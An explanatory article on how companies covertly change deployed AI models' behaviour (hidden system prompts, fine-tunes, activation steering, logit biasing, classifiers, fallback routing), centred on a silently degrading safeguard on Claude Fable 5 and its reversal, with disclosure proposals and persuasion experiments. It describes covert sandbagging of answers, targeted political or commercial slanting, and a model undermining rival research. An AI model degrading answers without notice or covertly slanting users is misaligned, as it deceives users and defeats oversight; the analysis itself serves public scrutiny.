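# Should hidden behaviour modifications of deployed AI models have to be disclosed?

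## How a deployed model's behaviour is changed, and what makes a change hidden

Companies can change how their AI assistants behave at any time after release, and users often cannot tell. A behaviour modification is any change a company makes to how a released model responds, whether through a new instruction, a filter, an adjustment to the model's internal calculations or further training. The company may be a developer, which trains the model, or a deployer, which builds a product on it, such as a bank's help desk or a shop's chat window. A modification is hidden when the company does not make it known to the people it affects.

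Many of these changes are routine maintenance. Whether companies should have to disclose them became a public dispute in June 2026, when the developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a restriction that users could not see. Anthropic then decided to make the restriction visible, Fortune (2026) reported. Some people want companies to tell everyone about such changes, some want them to tell regulators in confidence, and some would leave the matter to the companies. What a company could disclose depends on where in the system it made the change.

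### From question to answer

When a person types into a shop's chat window, the message passes through a serving stack, which is everything between the request and the answer: instructions, the model, filters, and rules that send a request to one model or another. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, warns that tests of a chatbot measure this whole system, but researchers tend to attribute the results to the model alone.

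Anthropic, for example, releases one set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) under two names. Vetted partners get Claude Mythos 5, and everyone else gets Claude Fable 5, which is the same model with extra safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5 scored 88% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line coding tasks, and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. The safeguards diverted about a fifth of Fable 5's attempts to an older model.

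The same invented example applies to every layer of the stack. An online shop runs an assistant on a developer's model and has a deal with a kettle brand, Alder. A shopper asks the assistant which kettle to buy for under £40. The shop wants it to recommend Alder rather than Alder's rival, Birch.

To produce the answer, the model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a few dozen layers of calculation. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers called activations. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The software turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. It then draws a token at random according to those probabilities and repeats the process for the next one. Suppose the next token is a brand name and the only candidates are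 Birch, with a score of 0, and Alder, with a score of −1. The probability of Alder, which the shop wants to increase, is then e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁰), or about 27%.

### Instructions and edits to the prompt

The simplest tool is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the stack places before the user's message, usually where the user can't see it. The model processes the instructions and the message as one text, so the instructions affect the score of every token that follows. The shop adds an instruction to recommend Alder first when kettles come up and to mention how reliable it is.

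Instructions like this work rather well. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a real catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were designated as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored titles higher, 22.4% of people picked one. The share was only slightly higher, at 26.8%, with a chatbot that just listed sponsored titles first, but it rose to 61.2% when the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade. Also instructing it to hide the persuasion reduced the share to 40.7%, but few participants could then identify the promoted titles. The pattern held across five leading models.

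Much softer wording can also change a model's behaviour. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeats an earlier experiment in which the system prompt contained only a mild sponsorship cue and the sponsored flight cost roughly twice as much. Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average.

Developers rely on the system prompt because they can rewrite it without changing the model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a passage about export controls from the system prompt of Claude Opus 5. The matter arose after the model's training data ends, and the passage includes the words "Claude knows about them only from this notice." In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic reports that the new model had become worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt of its own app, and left fixing the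 problem through training to future models.

The stack can also alter or add to the user's message before the model receives it. The shopper still sees the question as typed, but the model receives it with a paragraph of Alder's marketing copy added. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) describes such a design. The system fetches ordinary and sponsored material, marks the sponsored text with tags, appends it to the model's input, and has the model write one answer from both, subject to any disclaimers or opt-outs. The tags are meant for the model, so whether the shopper learns about the sponsored text depends on the disclaimer.

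### Changes to the weights

A fine-tune is further training. The shop, or the developer on its behalf, collects a few hundred or thousand questions about kettles, each with an example answer that praises Alder, and a training program adjusts the model's weights to make such answers more probable. The design in *Advertising in AI systems* also includes this step, using "golden" examples of well-placed advertisements. The preference is then in the weights rather than in an instruction, so reading the prompt won't reveal it.

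A full fine-tune can change every weight, producing a second copy of the whole model. It takes a lot of computing, and Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *FineSteer* that it can also make a model lose things it had learned. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) avoids most of the expense by freezing the original weights and training a small addition. In the best-known version, low-rank adaptation, a table of weights W becomes W + BA, where B and A are thin tables whose product has the same shape as W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many.

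The addition is a small separate file, so the stack can apply it to one request and leave it off the next. The shop could keep an Alder file and load it only when someone asks about kettles.

### Activation steering

Activation steering leaves the text and the weights alone and changes the activations while the model is generating. The formula is short:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is a steering vector (a list of the same length that points towards the desired behaviour), α is a number that sets how strongly v is applied, and h′ is what the next layer receives.

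The usual way to obtain v is to subtract one average activation from another. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 50 texts that showed a behaviour and 50 that lacked it, recorded the model's activations on them at a chosen layer, averaged each group and took the difference. They then added αv at that layer for each new token. An early method, Activation Addition, used a single pair of prompts and added the vector at one token only. A later one, Contrastive Activation Addition, averaged over many pairs and added the result throughout the answer, according to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026).

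With two activations per token in place of several thousand, the whole procedure fits on a few lines:

- Two texts that recommend Alder give activations (4, 1) and (2, 1). Their average is (3, 1).
- Two texts that recommend other brands give (1, 1) and (1, 3). Their average is (1, 2).
- The steering vector is the difference: v = (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1).
- The shopper's question gives h = (1, 2). With α = 0.5, h′ = (1, 2) + 0.5 × (2, −1) = (2, 1.5).

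Now suppose the later layers compute Alder's score as the first number minus the second, and leave Birch at 0. Without steering, the score is 1 − 2 = −1, which is the 27% from before. With steering it is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and Alder's probability rises to about 62%. (No real model stores a brand preference in two tidy numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.)

At a strength of α = 10, the toy activations become (21, −8), far from anything the later layers handled in training, and a real model steered that strongly tends to stop making sense. In one example from Fan and colleagues, a vector meant to add emojis turned an answer about machine learning into nothing but emojis. At moderate strengths the effect is smoother. *Steerable Chatbots* (2025) reports that how strongly a chatbot expressed preferences rose almost in proportion to the steering strength.

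Steering is less dependable than the formula suggests. Fan and colleagues tested the difference-of-averages method on 150 target behaviours, and it produced a coherent answer with the wanted behaviour in only 16 to 22% of cases, depending on the model. They tried many strengths on models far smaller than commercial ones, so a company that tuned α for a single purpose could expect better results. The vector can also pick up unintended features of the sample texts. If the texts that praise Alder are also longer, the vector will partly encode length, a problem that *AutoLexSteer* (2026) treats as central to the method.

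Steering can also have side effects. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests. The models still refused plainly harmful ones, but became much more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

A company can steer only certain kinds of request. Weng and colleagues multiply the vector by a gate g, so that h′ = h + αgv, and compute g from the request's activations. The value of g is close to 1 for requests that resemble the chosen kind and close to 0 for all others. For example, if the gate were designed for questions about kettles, steering would have almost no effect on answers about toasters.

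### Changes to sampling

The stack can also change the scores after the model has computed them, just before the draw. In Camargo's notation, z′ = z + λs, where z is a token's original score, s is how much the company wants that token, and λ is the strength of the change. If the shop adds 1.5 to Alder's score of −1, the score becomes 0.5 and the probability becomes 62%, the same as with steering. Someone who saw only the answers could not tell which of the two methods the shop had used.

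Developers already adjust scores in products to watermark text. Watermarking splits the vocabulary pseudorandomly into preferred and other tokens and slightly favours the preferred ones, which leaves a statistical mark that software can later detect. SynthID-Text brought this into large-scale use. Camargo argues that the same machinery could serve commercial interests, a practice he calls Probability Placement. He presents it as feasible and uses made-up figures. Besides making brand names more or less likely, the stack could make "reliable" more likely near Alder, or make Birch's faults more likely to come up than Alder's. Birch would still appear in the answers, so there would be no conspicuous gap, as there would be under an outright ban.

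### Classifiers, filters and fallback

A classifier is a separate model that labels requests or answers, and its label can trigger a block or some other intervention. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5's safeguard against hacking has two stages. A small detector checks the model's activations on all traffic. When it flags something, a second language model reviews the exchange, and the decision to block depends on both results.

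An output filter can block or alter the model's answer before the user sees it. The shop's filter might delete any sentence that ranks Birch above Alder, and the shopper would get a fluent answer with those sentences missing.

Users can easily mistake a classifier's block for the model's own refusal. According to Anthropic's developer guide, both return the status "refusal", and a separate field identifies the classifier. Companies also retune classifiers after launch. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% two months after release, because too many had stopped harmless work. The same question could therefore get a different response in August than in June.

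Fallback sends a flagged request to a different, usually weaker, model. Anthropic's technical documentation page *Refusals and fallback* describes the process for companies that build on its models and turn the feature on. The classifier declines the request and reports a category, such as cybersecurity or biology. The stack then picks a fallback model for that category and runs the request again, and the response names the model that answered. If the classifier interrupts a streamed answer, the second model continues from the text already written. For about an hour afterwards, messages in the same conversation can go straight to the fallback model. The shop could use the same mechanism for Alder by sending every question that mentions Birch to a cheap model that writes superficial comparisons.

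### Speed and aim

The layers differ in how fast a company can make or undo a change and how narrowly it can target one. The times below are rough, and a company's review process may well take longer than the engineering.

| Layer | Time to make or withdraw | Whom it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Minutes; someone edits a text | Usually everyone on a product; groups can get different versions |
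| Edit to the user's prompt | Minutes to set up; can differ each time | A single request or user |
| Full fine-tune | Days or weeks to make; quick to withdraw if the company kept the old weights | Everyone whom the stack sends to that copy |
| PEFT | Hours or days to train; immediate to switch on or off | A single request or user |
| Activation steering | Hours to build a vector; immediate to change its strength | A single request, user or token |
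| Sampling | Immediate for the strength; longer for a new scoring rule | A single request, user or token |
| Classifier or output filter | Immediate for the threshold; longer to retrain | Requests on a topic; chosen accounts can be exempt |
| Fallback | Immediate; someone changes a routing rule | A single request or conversation |

Engineers can also combine layers. In a conditional intervention, a trigger sets off an effect. For example, the stack might add the Alder paragraph, load the Alder file or apply the Alder vector only when a classifier detects a question about kettles. The trigger can also be a fact about the user. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, points out that a company could in theory aim such a change at a demographic group, a political party or one individual, and roll it back quickly. Camargo sketches a version in which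 the strength of the push depends on how receptive the user seems. Behaviour can also differ between users for ordinary reasons. Anthropic, for example, lifts some safeguards for customers it has vetted.

### What a company can hide, and from whom

"Hidden" can refer to three separate facts about a modification.

A company can hide that the modification exists, so that the shopper does not know the assistant has any instruction about brands. Most participants in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues were in this position until the researchers debriefed them.

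A company can disclose that a change exists but hide its content. A shop might announce that "our assistant may feature partner brands" without revealing the wording of the instruction, the list of partners or how strongly the assistant is told to promote them. Companies disclose content to different degrees, and even a fairly open one leaves some out. Anthropic publishes the categories in which its classifiers act but not the routing for each model, and some refusals carry no category. In those cases, the customer knows that a classifier intervened but is not given a reason.

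A developer can also hide when a modification is applied. The user may know that the modification exists, and perhaps roughly what it does, but cannot tell whether it affected a particular answer. Fable 5's original restriction was hidden in this way. The system card, which Willison (2026) quoted at the time, listed prompt modification, steering vectors and PEFT as possible methods, but users who triggered the restriction got no notice. By contrast, a "Sponsored" label beside a product shows when an instruction has been applied but reveals very little of its content.

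Five audiences matter, and each of these facts can be known to some of them and not to others. End users see the answer and any notice the product displays. Deployers see more, because the developer's system reports to their software. When a classifier stops a Fable 5 request in Anthropic's own app and another model takes over, the app tells the user. When this happens in a shop's product, the shop gets the report and can decide whether to tell the user. Auditors are outside experts whom a company allows to test its model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had this role when Anthropic gave it the launch version of Fable 5's hacking safeguards to attack. Regulators can demand information by law. The public includes journalists, researchers and competitors who may never use the product and rely on published documents.

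Who knows about a change depends on who made it. If the shop writes the Alder instruction, the shop knows about it, the shopper does not, and the developer may never have looked at it. If the developer trains a preference for Alder into the weights, the shopper does not know and the shop may not either.

Published documents also differ in what they cover. A model spec is a developer's statement of how its model should behave. Forethought uses "system spec" for a statement that covers the whole serving stack. If a shop's system prompt contains an instruction about kettles, that instruction could appear only in a system spec.

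## Claude Fable 5: an invisible restriction and its withdrawal

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it announced most of the model's new safeguards. In the launch post, it listed three subjects that its classifiers would look for: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers). An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer any request the classifiers flagged, and Anthropic promised that "users will be informed whenever this occurs." It expected this switch to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions.

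The post left out a fourth subject, which Anthropic described only in the 319-page system card it published alongside the model. There, Anthropic stated that users would get no notice.

### The passage on page 13

The fourth safeguard applied to "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most capable language models. Anthropic's examples were the pipelines that feed text to a new model in training, the systems that spread the training across many chips, and the design of the chips themselves. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but the company would weaken the answers through prompt modification, steering vectors or PEFT. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews each major system card, preserved the original wording in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), including the sentence "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model."

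Anthropic expected little change in the model's behaviour beyond the intended loss of effectiveness, and wrote that Claude would "still respond helpfully." It did not quantify how much worse the weakened answers would be.

It estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That is negligible for most customers, but it could be a large share of the requests from the few organisations concerned. If 0.1% of organisations each sent an average number of requests, together they would send 0.1% of the total, and the affected 0.03% would be almost a third of their requests. If they sent ten times the average, it would still be about 3%.

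Anthropic said the restriction was for safety. In a February risk report, it had warned that it might end up "accelerating other AI developers" whose systems were as dangerous as its own but had weaker safeguards, though it said it was unsure how severe this risk was. Recent models had also become able to speed up their own development. The company's terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but such a ban mainly restrains people who are willing to follow it. A technical restriction would also hold back "the actors most willing to violate these terms." These reasons did not explain why the company would not tell users when it was weakening their answers.

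### The objections

Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that protests began on social media within hours. An AI researcher pointed out in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) that people were angry for two separate reasons: Anthropic was withholding its best model's abilities from AI research, and it was doing so silently.

Several critics focused on Anthropic's failure to tell users when the restriction was active. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade machine-learning research without telling the user. Willison, who believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced a silent intervention, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with the company's goals. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works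 on open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* (2026) that a model that gets less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned." He did not object in the same way to the cybersecurity and biology filters. He thought they could be frustrating, but that Anthropic was within its rights to use them, and it told people when they were triggered. He asked why Anthropic did not use the same kind of classifier for AI research.

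Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic would keep using its top model for its own frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried to do the same. He said the frontier would therefore keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. Will Brown of the startup Prime Intellect read the company's message as "We don't trust anybody else to do AI research," according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* (2026). Ball thought the "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as hype to justify monopolistic behaviour.

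Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, suggested that Fable would now be "a bit dumb" about the AI side of research on Alzheimer's disease. That goes well beyond the published wording, which was about training systems and chips. But nobody outside the company could check what the classifier restricted, and the boundary is hard to set because much AI safety research also involves training models. In *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, the researcher described asking many friends in AI safety whether their work would trigger the restriction. Almost none of them could tell, and they hesitated to use Fable at all.

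The same post argues that hiding the restriction would make classifier mistakes harder to fix. Anthropic's classifiers had often flagged harmless requests in the past, and they improved partly because annoyed users complained. Users who do not know their request was flagged cannot complain about it, so the company would lose both the information and some of the pressure to fix the error. Academics also worried that they might unknowingly measure the weakened version if they tested Fable's skill at AI research, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* (2026).

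Press accounts differ on how people found out about the restriction, which matters for the disclosure question. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (2026) reports that researchers noticed the odd behaviour themselves and that the model's documentation did not mention it. The second claim is wrong, because the system card described the restriction from the first day. The other accounts say the outcry began when people read that description, not when anyone noticed a weakened answer. Anthropic had therefore disclosed that the restriction existed and roughly what it did, but not when it was affecting an answer. A customer who read only the launch post and then used the product would not have learned of the restriction.

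### The reversal

Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday 10 June, a day after the release. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. In a longer statement on social media, which Mowshowitz reproduced, the company said it had chosen invisible safeguards because it could target them more narrowly and ship them sooner. It now said users "should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why."

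The restriction on frontier development stayed, but flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests already did. Users of Anthropic's own apps would see a notice each time this happened. Companies using the API, which connects their own software to the model, would get a refusal with a stated reason unless they had turned on fallback to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic warned that because people can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, the company would have to make the safeguard broader, which would flag more harmless requests until it improved the classifiers. It also told users how to report mistakes, including through a thumbs-down button in its apps and an appeal form for API customers. One reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* soon triggered the new version while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper.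 Opus 4.8 took over and did the work well enough that the reader would not have known about the switch without the notice.

On 11 June, Anthropic rewrote the relevant passages of the system card, which now describes a visible safeguard. The changelog mentions the earlier version but doesn't reproduce its text, so the original wording survives in copies other people made. The company also deleted a footnote about the alignment of models running under the first restriction.

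The critics were only partly satisfied. Mowshowitz, who had called the secrecy a serious mistake, gave the quick reversal an A+ but the explanation a B−, because he wanted the company to take more ownership of the error. Lambert welcomed the change but said it did not fully repair the broken trust. Willison (2026) thought it would have been much better to drop the whole category of refusals, so disclosing the restriction could not resolve his objection.

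### The conflict with Claude's constitution

Anthropic trains its models to follow Claude's constitution, which serves as its model spec. According to a passage quoted by Forethought, Claude should either help "to the best of its ability" or make clear where it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response." Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability.

Under the June restriction, a flagged user would not have received full help or a warning. Forethought writes only that the restriction "plausibly" ran contrary to the constitution. This caution makes sense because the constitution sets out how Claude should behave, and here the company was withholding the help. Claude might have given the best answer it could with an altered prompt or altered activations, possibly without knowing that anything had changed, so on a literal reading it did not deceive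 anyone.

A promise that covers only what the model does by itself is not much use to the person who asked the question. Anthropic publishes the constitution partly so that people know what to expect from Claude, and a user cannot tell whether a poor answer comes from the model's own choice or from a steering vector. The company could keep such a promise while users still got the behaviour it rules out. The visible fallback removes most of the conflict, since the user learns that Fable 5 has not answered and can look for help elsewhere.

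The system card contained a similar tension. Anthropic's assessment of what could go wrong if the model acted on bad motives included the possibility that Claude would undermine research at other well-resourced AI developers. Mowshowitz pointed out the awkwardness of listing this risk while adding a safeguard meant to make Claude less useful for that research. The model would make the decision in the first case and Anthropic in the second, and a company can answer for its decisions in ways that a model cannot. Still, an engineer at a rival company could see the same result in either case.

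### Apparent distress in early prototypes

Anthropic kept one account of the original restriction in the revised card's section on model welfare. The company is unsure whether its models have experiences that matter morally, and it monitors them for signs of distress. According to Anthropic, early prototypes of the restriction produced such signs in deployed copies of Mythos 5. The prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, similar to a pattern the company had named "answer thrashing" in an earlier model.

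The developers then tracked apparent distress through outward markers and through probes that read the model's internal activations. They found no increase in the launched version compared with the model without the restriction. They also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic says it resolved the central ones before the launch. The model preferred the visible replacement but still expressed some reservations.

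A model's stated preferences are hard to weigh, but the reasoning failures are easier to interpret. Anthropic tried to make the model worse at one kind of task, and its first attempts disrupted the model's reasoning badly enough to look like distress. Anthropic says it fixed this, but outsiders had only its word that the launched version had "minimal behavioral impact" on other tasks. The company consulted the model about the restriction before telling the public, and the prototypes and interviews suggest it had thought about the design for some time.

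### The safeguard since June

Soon after the visible version of the restriction began, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both went offline for a separate reason. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the two models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access resumed the next day.

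By December 2026 the safeguard covered Fable 5 and its successors, Fable 5.1 and 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Flagged requests about frontier development now go to the newer Opus 5, still with a notice to the user. Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and they can reword it or choose a weaker model. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't type can trigger a switch.

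The company describes the scope as a "narrow set" of tasks. Its examples still include training infrastructure and chip design, and now also include some specialised programming for non-standard chips. They no longer include pretraining pipelines, which were listed in June. Since these are only examples, the change does not show whether the classifier has become narrower.

Anthropic also explains the safeguard differently in different documents. In the system card, it justifies the safeguard by the danger of speeding up less careful developers. In its technical documentation, it defines the same category as requests that could help develop competing AI models, which its commercial terms restrict. Both reasons may be sincere, and Mowshowitz considers both legitimate. But a customer who reads only the documentation would think the safeguard is a commercial rule, as many critics suspected in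 June.

The safeguard is still easy to miss until one encounters it. A copy of the launch post from November 2026 still lists only the original three subjects. In the executive summary and introduction of the Fable 5.1 system card, published in September, Anthropic names biology and cybersecurity but not frontier development. People now learn about the safeguard mainly from the notice at the point of use.

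A wrongly flagged user may also have to pay. Anthropic charges for requests that this classifier blocks before the model writes anything, and says the charge is meant to disrupt organised attempts to get around its safeguards. It does not charge for cybersecurity blocks at the same stage. It says this is because false positives are rarest in the categories it bills, but the help page doesn't include a false-positive rate.

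## The case for telling users and the public

Supporters of public disclosure mostly start from people like the shopper in the earlier example. She doesn't know that the shop has instructed its assistant to prefer one brand, and nothing in the answer's wording warns her, so she takes it as honest advice. Someone who knows that a salesman earns commission on Alder kettles can discount his praise, ask about Birch or try another shop, but the shopper doesn't know she has a reason to do any of this.

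An engineer who asks a model for help with a training pipeline, and doesn't know that the answer has been weakened, may blame his own design and drop it. If he knew, he could ask another model or a colleague.

### Influence without consent

Some supporters would object even if the kettle turned out to be a good one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, hold that covert influence is objectionable because its purpose is concealed. The shopper agreed to take advice, but she could not have agreed to a sales pitch she didn't know about.

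Burtell and Mahmood (2026) apply the same idea to the public as a whole in *AI Transparency*, a policy brief written in March for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. They argue that AI products must not shape public opinion from the top down without the public's consent. They mention Google's image generator, which drew racially diverse Nazi soldiers in 2024. They think people found out about Google's design choices only because the pictures clashed with basic history. People have no such obvious way to check a slanted answer about tax policy.

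### When the serving stack overrides the spec

Forethought's main worry is that hidden modifications can mislead people who rely on existing documents and tests. A company can publish a model spec and then use a classifier to switch on different behaviour for selected questions, as with Fable 5. Similarly, suppose an outside laboratory tests a model in September and finds that it treats two political parties evenly. In October, the company starts applying a steering vector to questions about the election. The September result no longer describes the answers voters get, though it is still true of the weights. Forethought considers such a change far easier to hide than a change in what the company trains the model to do, and concludes that this makes earlier work on model specs, including its author's own, less important.

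The developer and the deployer may also each add instructions that the other can't see, as Neumann, Zafar and colleagues point out in *Position is Power* (2025). Users can't rely on the assistant to reveal these instructions when asked. Microsoft, for example, gives companies that use OpenAI's models on its cloud a suggested system prompt, which instructs the model to refuse to reveal its rules because they are "confidential and permanent."

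Neumann and colleagues tested how much a hidden instruction can change what a model writes. They had six commercial models write 200-word descriptions of 50 demographic groups, from union leaders to Buddhists, for readers from each of those groups. Either the system prompt or a user message identified the reader's group. A sentiment classifier rated how negative each description was. For each group described, the researchers measured the gap between the most and least negative ratings across readers, then averaged the gaps. In five of the six models, the average gap was larger when the system prompt identified the reader. GPT-4o mini showed practically no difference.

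When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo." When the user gave the same information in a message, the model wrote that centrists draw ideas from both the left and the right. Someone who saw only one answer would have no way of knowing the other existed.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the system prompt also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity," and the user's message did not. Some of the difference may come from that instruction rather than from placement in the system prompt. This hardly matters for the disclosure question, because a deployer can write the same instruction, the user can't see it, and a test of the model without it would miss the effect. But the experiment measured only what the models wrote, not whether the descriptions changed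 anyone's mind.

### Changes aimed at a group, and pressure from governments

A conditional intervention can change the answers some people get while everyone else gets ordinary ones. Forethought points out that companies have not clearly pledged not to use such interventions for political ends, and that outsiders would find it very hard to know if one did. It does not accuse any company of doing so. It also worries that once a company has built the tools and skills, governments could press it to use them, as they have pressed social media companies to hide or promote certain kinds of speech.

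Camargo considers a hypothetical state that requires AI assistants to frame chosen policy topics its way. An assistant asked about a new regulation could emphasize consumer protection and accountability, or compliance costs and paperwork. Both answers could be accurate, so a user who checked each fact would find nothing wrong. The hidden modification would only make one set of facts more likely to come up, and the assistant would behave normally on every other subject.

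Burtell and Mahmood fear the companies more than the government. They recall that social media platforms removed Donald Trump and suppressed a story about Hunter Biden's laptop, and they cite research in which 23 of 24 language models leaned left on political tests. They also quote an exchange from April 2025 in which the investor Paul Graham suggested that OpenAI bias ChatGPT towards "better policies." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied, "thanks for the feature request; we'll do it."

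That reply may well have been a joke, and a left-leaning test score doesn't show that anyone hid a modification. Burtell and Mahmood themselves write that a model can pick up a political lean from its training data or from the people who rate its answers, without anyone programming it in. But unless companies publish their design decisions, the public has little way to tell a deliberate lean from an accidental one.

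Distrust of AI companies crosses party lines, partly because each side can imagine the other in control. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, note that Trump has frequently called AI "woke." Prominent Democrats have questioned its neutrality because its output may reproduce the biases in human writing, and organisers on the left have started a "QuitGPT" movement. Not all of these people have asked for a disclosure rule, but those who have asked for more openness are an unusual mix of a think tank close to Trump, a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and, since the Fable 5 dispute, several developers of open models.

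### Choosing between products

Burtell and Mahmood also argue that if a company had to publish that it steers its model towards a political aim, customers who disliked the aim could leave. They do not want the government to decide which values a model should have, but they think "the American people deserve to know where the dial is set." Few customers would read the published documents themselves, but Burtell and Mahmood expect specialist groups to do it for them, much as child safety groups already turn information about films into guidance for parents.

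Businesses are buyers too, and they may be better able than the public to use a spec. A bank that builds a help desk on a developer's model has lawyers and engineers who can read a spec. The bank may not know what the developer's instructions contain, even though customers will hold it responsible for the model's answers.

Disclosure could also help people who sue AI developers. If most developers publish that they have a certain safeguard, a plaintiff can show that a developer without it fell below the industry's known standard. Burtell and Mahmood expect this risk to make companies improve their safeguards before anyone sues.

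The market argument assumes that customers can find a model with different restrictions. If the few strongest models all had similar restrictions, comparing their specs would inform buyers without giving them more choice. The argument also assumes that the specs are true. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that a statement of purpose depends on what the company chooses to report, and they want such statements to be binding and open to audit.

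### A pledge and two kinds of system spec

Forethought proposes two voluntary measures. In the first, an AI company would publicly pledge not to use undisclosed, conditional interventions to degrade or alter answers. Employees who found such an intervention could then cite the pledge if they decided to blow the whistle.

A bare pledge of this kind might have permitted Fable 5's original restriction, because Anthropic had disclosed it in the system card. Forethought therefore wants the pledge to require prominent disclosure, so that an obscure passage in a system card would not be enough. Even with that addition, the pledge covers only conditional changes, so a company could slant every answer for every user without breaking it.

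The other proposal, a system spec, would cover that case. A company could declare that its model spec applies with equal weight to any setup in which it deploys the model. Anthropic's constitution would then have applied to the classifiers and steering vectors as well as to Claude. Or the company could publish a separate document on how the whole system behaves.

Burtell and Mahmood use the same term, "system specification," but they want Congress to make it compulsory for the largest developers. In the meantime, the government could require it from the companies it buys from. The document would have to set out:

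- the training objectives, intended values and behavioural targets;
- the policies for answering different categories of question;
- known limitations and areas of uncertainty;
- "post-training modifications" that shape the system's output and values.

The last item is ambiguous because "post-training" in the industry usually means the fine-tuning that follows a model's main training run. A company could read the clause as covering its fine-tunes but not its system prompt, steering vectors or filters. The brief names system prompts and moderation systems as places where a slant can enter, so the clause was probably meant to include them. A law would need to list the layers it covers.

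Neither proposal would help the shopper much, because both are aimed at AI companies. If the shop writes the Alder instruction, the developer could publish a complete and honest spec that doesn't mention kettles. The proposals also depend heavily on insiders. Forethought describes the protection a pledge would give as "rather weak" and expects outside verification to follow. Burtell and Mahmood would protect whistleblowers by law and possibly give them a share of any penalty.

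### How far a hidden slant moves people

The political arguments assume that a slant people don't know about can change what they think. Several experiments have tested this directly.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant, powered by GPT-3, that suggested how to continue. They did not know that the software was inserting extra lines into their text before sending it to the model. These lines prompted the model to explain why social media is good for one group and why it is bad for the other.

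People with the favourable assistant were twice as likely to argue in favour of social media as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Cohen's *d*, which expresses the size of such shifts in standard deviations, was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. Having help can't by itself explain the result, because the two assistants moved people in opposite directions.

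Few participants noticed the slant. Of those who already agreed with the assistant, 10% found its suggestions unbalanced, and even among those who disagreed, only 30% did.

Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues published a follow-up in March 2026 with more than 2,500 people, covering more serious subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw biased suggestions, including those who accepted none, ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale.

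A chatbot's hidden slant can also shift people's choices away from their own party's positions. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans divide a city's spare money between four services after discussing it with a chatbot. Hidden instructions made some of the chatbots liberal and others conservative. Democrats who talked to a conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who talked to a liberal one gave education 5.0 points more and cut public safety by 6.6 points.

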